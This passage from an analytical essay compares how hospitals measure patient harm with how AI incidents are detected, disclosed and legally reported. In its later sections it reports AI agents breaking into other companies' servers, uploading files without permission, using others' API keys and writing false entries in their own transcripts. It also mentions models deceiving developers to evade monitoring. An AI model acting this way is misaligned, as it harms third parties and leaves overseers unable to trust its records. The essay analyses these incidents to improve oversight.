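| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |

A hospital that replaced staff reports with the trigger tool could therefore see its count rise almost ninetyfold without harming one more patient.

The last column of the table comes from a separate check at one of the hospitals, where a team led by doctors reviewed everything on file about the same patients, including their long-term health histories and financial records. This is a much stronger test of sensitivity than Anthropic's, which checked whether its search recovered four already known incidents. The hospital also tried a classification that uses many more diagnosis codes than the Patient Safety Indicators. That classification identified 46.6% of the harmed patients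 but wrongly flagged about 10% of the unharmed ones, while the trigger tool flagged no unharmed patients.

The three totals add up to 393, which is also the paper's combined total for all the methods. Taken literally, this means that no two methods found the same event. If some events were counted more than once, there were fewer than 393 different events. The paper does not discuss the overlap, so its figures cannot be used for a capture–recapture estimate of how many events all three methods missed.

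Classen and colleagues say that neither staff reports nor the indicators seemed better at detecting more severe events, but their data leave some doubt about this. In the three most severe categories, the trigger tool found 26 of 33 events, the indicators found five and staff reports found two. Staff reports accounted for 6% of these events and 0.6% of the milder ones. Of the eight deaths, the trigger tool and the indicators found four each. These numbers are too small to settle the question, but they are a reason not to assume that the ninetyfold difference holds for the most severe events.

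All the authors had some affiliation with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which paid for part of the study, so they had an interest in the tool's success. Counting events generously might have raised the total of 354 somewhat, but it could hardly explain why staff reported only four.

The study found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions, nine times the Harvard rate of 3.7%. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since Classen and colleagues also counted harm that needed only extra monitoring or treatment. Dropping their mildest category removes 227 of the 393 events and leaves about 21 per 100 admissions, still far above the Harvard rate. They suggest that patients had also become sicker since 1984. The three hospitals were large referral centres, which may treat more complicated cases than the average New York hospital.

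### Why staff did not report the harm

Forgetfulness and fear of blame do not explain most unreported harm. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) asked hospitals about cases of harm that its own reviewers had found in the records of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012, estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of harmful events. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. More reminders would mainly help with that last group.

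In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events, Limiting Information Needed* examined a newer set of cases, from October 2018, and found that hospitals had missed 49% of them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed cases as harm and described them as known complications or side effects. They agreed that they should have captured 8%. Several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement when they treated the German wiki as a research finding, although they knew what their agents had done.

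The newer study also gave hospitals credit for events captured by other surveillance systems, so comparing it with the older one doesn't show that reporting improved. The later research also looked at whether hospitals reported events to outside authorities. Of 266 harmful events, hospitals had definitely captured 94. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A regulator who saw only those five reports would know very little about how often patients were harmed.

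### When two reviewers read the same record

Record review finds far more than staff reports do, but it depends on judgement. In the Harvard study, a second team reviewed 318 records again. The two reviews agreed in 89% of cases on whether an adverse event had occurred. This sounds better than it is, because most of the records contained no adverse event, and two reviewers who rarely find one will often agree by chance. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

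*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance was 72.6%, so kappa was (0.893 − 0.726) ÷ (1 − 0.726), or 0.61. At least one of the reviews found an adverse event in 69 of the records, but both found one in only 35.

The two reviews agreed in 93% of cases on whether there was negligence, meaning care below the accepted standard, yet kappa was only 0.24. At least one review found negligence in 25 records, but both found it in only four of them. Judgments about fault are much less consistent than judgments about whether the patient was injured.

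Later studies of the trigger tool have found similar agreement on adverse events, with an average kappa of 0.65, according to a review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*.

The two Harvard reviews agreed more closely on the total number of adverse events, 48 in one and 56 in the other, than on individual cases. When reviewers disagree in both directions, many of their disagreements cancel out in a rate. This is little help to an AI company that finds three or four serious incidents and publishes each one, since a single disputed case can change its total by a quarter or more.

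### The same care with a worse ending

Reviewers of old records usually know how the patient fared. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether this affects how they judge the care. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, with identical care but a temporary injury changed to a permanent one, or the reverse. They divided the versions at random into two sets and asked 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to judge the care.

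Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Psychologists call this outcome bias. Unlike hindsight bias, it leads the reviewer to rate the decision itself lower because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) found this bias in judgements of medical decisions and gambles, even though participants felt that outcomes should not count.

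Outcome bias may have affected the Harvard results. The doctors in that study attributed 22% of the mildest injuries to negligence, but 51% of the deaths. Careless treatment may well do more damage, so some of this gap could be real. But the 29-point gap is about the size of the effect that Caplan and colleagues produced by changing only the outcome. The cases in the two studies were too different to subtract one figure from the other.

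To remedy this, AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by the American government, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the care. This is fairly easy with AI transcripts, because someone could cut a transcript off just before an agent's action succeeds or fails and ask reviewers whether the action was within the agent's instructions. The same method could test the responders' decision to let OpenAI's ExploitGym run continue on 27 June. A panel would see the alert and what staff knew that day, mixed with alerts that no incident followed, and wouldn't be told which alert preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

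### Repeating one search for six years

The trigger tool's totals also vary widely between studies. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* cites a review of record-review studies in which rates ranged from 7 to 51 adverse events per 100 admissions. Comparing different teams' rates is therefore a poor way to tell which hospital is safer or whether care has improved.

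The better approach is to keep the method fixed and apply it to random samples from successive periods. Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care*, did this for ten hospitals in North Carolina. Their reviewers used the trigger tool on 100 admissions from each quarter between 2002 and 2007, 2,400 in all. They read the records in random order, so becoming stricter or more tired during the work would affect all the years alike. One group of nurses worked at the hospitals and another came from outside, which gave some protection against staff being lenient about their own hospital.

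According to Classen and colleagues, the study showed a high rate of harm that had not changed over time, despite notable efforts to improve safety in the state. The efforts may still have helped. If patients became sicker over those years, or staff recorded problems more fully, the measured rate could have stayed flat even as care improved. Reviewing records in random order does not correct for changes in the records themselves.

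Small samples also make small improvements hard to see. If 25 of 100 admissions in one quarter involve harm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, so detecting a trend takes many such samples. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that takes less work, in which reviewers at a 650-bed Swedish hospital read 20 random records every month for four years.

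The national figures for Medicare patients have not changed much either. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports harm to 25% of patients in October 2018, compared with 27% in October 2008. The newer estimate comes from 770 patients, so its sampling error is about three points either way. The two-point fall is too small to count as evidence of safer care.

### Patients' charts and agents' transcripts

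Anthropic's two-stage search has the same basic design as the trigger tool, but it uses a web address or public IP address as the clue instead of an antidote. Hospital reviewers, however, look for many kinds of clue, so they can still notice harm when one is absent. A similar list for AI agents might include passwords the tester did not supply, deleted files and repeated failures to end a run.

An agent's transcript is in some ways a better record than a patient's chart. Hospital staff do not write everything down, and Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read the records later. Logging software can record every command an agent gives and every result it receives. A computer can also search all the transcripts, whereas the Harvard team reviewed about 1% of New York's admissions in 1984.

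Serious AI incidents, however, are so much rarer that the hospitals' way of measuring trends does not work for them. In Anthropic's July search, about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in, so a random sample of 795 of those runs would have had only a 3% chance of containing even one. Repeated samples would suit only more common behaviour, such as cheating.

Hospital charts and agent transcripts also differ in who writes them. A chart combines entries from nurses, doctors, pharmacists and laboratory machines, so one person's mistake or lie may conflict with what others recorded. The agent under investigation writes much of the transcript, and some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in theirs.

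The trigger tool works partly because hospitals treat the patients they harm. Staff give the antidote or repeat the operation, and they record the treatment in the same chart as the mistake. When an agent breaks into someone else's server, the owner repairs the damage, and any record of the repair is in the owner's files.

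## Public tallies: incident databases, company disclosures and legal reports

Most people who ask how often AI systems go wrong have no transcripts to sample, so they cannot check reported incidents the way a hospital can check its staff's reports against a sample of patients' charts. They rely instead on public databases, voluntary company disclosures and, more recently, reports required by law.

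### From news reports to incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI systems, mostly press articles. Its editors file all the reports about one event under one number, so each event adds one to the database's total. *Incident 1604*, the entry for the Hugging Face intrusion, contains twelve reports: eight press articles, three posts by OpenAI or Hugging Face, and a reconstruction of the attack by outside researchers.

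The number of reports measures how much people wrote about an event, so it is a poor guide to how serious the event was. Articles also don't correspond one-to-one with incidents. One of the twelve opens with the incident in UK AISI's tests, which happened about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The entry gives 11 July as the date of the incident, which an editor inferred from Hugging Face's account of the weekend before it disclosed the intrusion. The editor's notes add other dates, including 9 July, when the agents began creating the nearly one million shortened links they used in the attack. Dating incidents by when they occurred is good practice, but it means totals for past years can keep growing. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that a model had uploaded files without permission in October 2025. If the editors add that case, the total for 2025 will rise, so any citation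 of a yearly total should include the date it was looked up.

A count of victims based on the same entry would be too low. The entry lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, but one of its twelve reports, from Reuters, describes how the agents also compromised a customer of Modal Labs.

The database's editors also group a new case under an earlier one, as a "variant", if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This keeps one fault from filling the database, but it also means that a type of incident could become a hundred times more common without adding to the count. For example, if OpenAI's agents had left messages on fifty more wikis, the database might still list one incident.

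The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect and classify news reports as they appear. This is faster, but the entries can be very different from a break-in. The OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025) describes a laboratory finding that flawed training data can lead a model to behave harmfully. An AI model wrote the summary. The explanation for the entry's label cites a risk of harm, not actual harm. The entry is dated 18 June 2025, the day OpenAI published the research. A total that includes such entries is partly a count of news about AI safety.

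Neither collection could include Google's three break-ins before they became public in September. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases also leave out sensitive evidence that investigators need to explain an incident, such as an agent's written reasoning. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems that record near misses as well as accidents, but a newspaper has little reason to cover an attack that an AI agent considered and then abandoned.

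### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise to publish

OpenAI admits that its disclosures used to be "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It often waited until it had several cases to publish together, or included cases in the documentation for a new model. It announced a new procedure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

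The procedure covers a wide range of behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This definition includes both an invented citation and an attack on another company, and it sets no minimum level of harm. OpenAI says it favours disclosure when it is unsure whether a case matters, but it does not promise to publish every odd output, so someone still has to choose which ones to publish.

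Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Technical staff decide whether to publish it. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership, Fried and Sabin report. Everyone involved in these decisions works for OpenAI. The framework is voluntary, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that the company remains free to withhold cases.

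OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. This could make disclosure much faster. If the twelve days had run from discovery, the cases OpenAI discovered on 25 May would have been public by about 10 June instead of 16 September.

The slower track for complex cases has no fixed deadline. According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI says it would have put the Hugging Face intrusion on this track. Some delay is reasonable because a victim may need time to close a security hole before other attackers read about it. But the track leaves the most serious incidents without a deadline. OpenAI says it may publish a short notice before it finishes investigating. A fixed deadline for that notice would protect victims almost as well and let outsiders count the case.

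Each report is supposed to describe what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. These details are useful to people who study causes, but the reports are hard to add up. Forlini notes that OpenAI gave a figure of 27 for one behaviour, said that another had occurred "many" times, and gave no figure for a third that had happened more than once. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI warned that the first six reports did not cover all the cases it knew about or their full range of severity. OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

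Anthropic promised in September to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". All four incidents it had disclosed by then involved unauthorised access to other people's systems, which is a much higher threshold for disclosure than OpenAI's.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires "frontier developers", the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

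The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident. The first is accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by a California Assembly committee describes as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute's definition also includes a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

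New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and its amended definition of a safety incident is close to California's. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches.

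| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

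The same event can fall under one rule and not another. The Hugging Face intrusion was probably a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. OpenAI recognised its agents' involvement on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report the breach. No public account mentions a death or injury, so the intrusion seems to fall outside California's definition unless the provision on deceptive models covers it. The same is true of the other break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026.

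California's attorney general describes 80 OpenAI incidents as showing a "loss of control", but SB 53 uses that phrase only for events that kill or injure someone. The state could therefore sue over 80 incidents and still receive few or no reports under SB 53, even if every developer followed the law's reporting rule. The Next Web finds a similar gap in the EU code, because thousands of agents' messages on a German wiki don't clearly count as either a security breach or a serious harm.

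It is also uncertain which companies California's law covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI. The list may have grown since, and a statewide total could rise simply because the law covers more companies.

The reporting section of the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts individual reports from California's public records law, so the public will not see them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report, but its figures will be anonymised and combined, so readers will be unable to compare companies.

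A developer's report must give the date of the incident, but the statute does not require the date of discovery. Officials can estimate the discovery date, because a developer that meets the deadline files within 15 days of discovering the incident. They could then publish the typical delay between occurrence and discovery without naming anyone. That would help readers tell whether a rise in reports came from new incidents or from searches of old logs.

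### The incentive not to search

All three reporting periods start when the developer learns of an incident. The California Assembly analysis instead describes a deadline of 15 days after the incident itself, which no developer could reliably meet. Under that rule, Anthropic's report of the January break-in would have been about six months overdue when the company discovered the break-in in August. Counting from discovery is fairer, but a developer that never searches its logs may never have anything to report.

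A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer *R* in bad publicity and legal trouble, while an incident that outsiders find first costs it *L*. If outsiders find a share *q* of all incidents, then searching pays only when

*q* × *L* > *R*

If outsiders find one incident in ten, a company has an incentive to disclose an incident only if being caught hiding it would hurt the company more than ten times as much as disclosing it. The penalty must be even larger to offset the expense of searching for incidents.

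This leaves out an important benefit of searching: a developer can fix a fault before it leads to something worse. Anthropic searched its records and published the results although no law required it to, so the incentive does not stop every company from searching. There is little direct evidence that it has stopped a search. The main example is the Reuters report that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged a wider investigation, which OpenAI denies.

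A developer can also delay the moment of discovery. If OpenAI's package-server message board had been reportable in California, the 15 days could have ended in mid-June if counted from the first sighting, or on 4 August if counted from the day OpenAI understood where the activity had led. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also started the clock when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That rule is sensible for alerts that staff saw and set aside, but it would not start the clock for an incident recorded only in logs that nobody had opened.

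Developers need a duty to look for those incidents. The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing one, because it requires developers of the most capable models to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. But the methods suggested in the code of practice mainly rely on information from outsiders, such as reading news reports and incident databases and making it easy for users to complain. Anthropic's break-ins did not appear in any of these sources before Anthropic disclosed them.

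California lets companies decide much of how they find and report safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on how the company detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking the law, but a penalty for failing to look for incidents is hard to enforce unless the rule says which runs a developer must search, how often, and what share of planted test cases its scanner must find.

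A search also requires records, which Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep and give to investigators on request. A rule that applies only after someone has identified an incident would preserve the file on that incident but could let the developer delete thousands of unread transcripts. To allow a later search, developers would have to keep the raw logs of risky runs before anyone suspected a problem. Keeping these logs raises serious privacy problems for customers' conversations, but far fewer for a company's own tests.

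Outside access would raise *q*, the share of incidents that come to light without the developer's help. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic is an example, though both companies agreed to it voluntarily. California also lets the public report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. If the researchers who found the German wiki had sent the state their evidence, they would have had no guarantee that an official would read it, even if the case was serious enough to report.

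Employees can raise *q* too. *The New York Times* reported that top OpenAI executives ignored security warnings that two employees gave them months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The article is one of the twelve in the AI Incident Database's entry. OpenAI's new right of appeal would have taken such a complaint to the same level of the company. SB 53 protects some employees who go to the authorities, but mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a strange transcript may not qualify. Even complete legal protection would help only with incidents that an employee already knows about.

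California's confidentiality affects the other side of the calculation by lowering *R*. A developer may be more willing to search if its findings go to an office that cannot easily release them. But the public then gets a yearly total instead of a list it can check, which seems too secretive for incidents whose victims have already repaired their systems.

### What makes two counts comparable

Someone who compared OpenAI's six reports of 16 September with the four incidents Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, to find out which company's models caused more trouble, would need the following information.

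| Information | OpenAI's six reports | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Not published | Number of runs with an open connection not published |
| Share of records searched | Not published | 481 million transcripts searched, but total held not published |
| Search method | Each report covers how staff found that case | Two-stage search, which found all four known incidents |
| Severity threshold | "Unexpected or concerning" behaviour | Unauthorised access to other people's systems |
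| Unit of count | A case, which may cover one event or many | An intrusion, with seven runs in all |
| Occurrence dates | Months for some cases | Months for some incidents |

Anthropic published much more information than OpenAI, but neither published enough to calculate a rate. Their different thresholds for counting an incident are enough to make a comparison meaningless. By Anthropic's standard, at most one of OpenAI's six cases would count, the one in which a model used other people's exposed API keys. The others involved hidden mistakes, unauthorised uploads and messages on OpenAI's own server. The six cases also exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI had disclosed separately.

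If companies did publish this information, readers could correct for much of the difference between searches:

*rate = incidents found ÷ (runs searched × sensitivity)*

Two hypothetical companies each made 400,000 risky runs last year and use the same threshold and unit to count incidents. The first searched a random 200,000 of its runs with a scanner that finds 80% of incidents, and found 12. The second searched a random 50,000 with a scanner that finds 40%, and found four. The first company's estimated rate is 12 ÷ (200,000 × 0.8), or 7.5 per 100,000 runs. The second's is 4 ÷ (50,000 × 0.4), or 20 per 100,000, which is nearly three times as high even though the company found a third as many incidents.

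Even then, the counts would be weak evidence that the second company's models are more dangerous. If the true rates were equal, chance would give the second company at least four of the 16 incidents about 9% of the time. Combining several years of data would help, provided both companies recorded when each incident happened and kept their methods the same.
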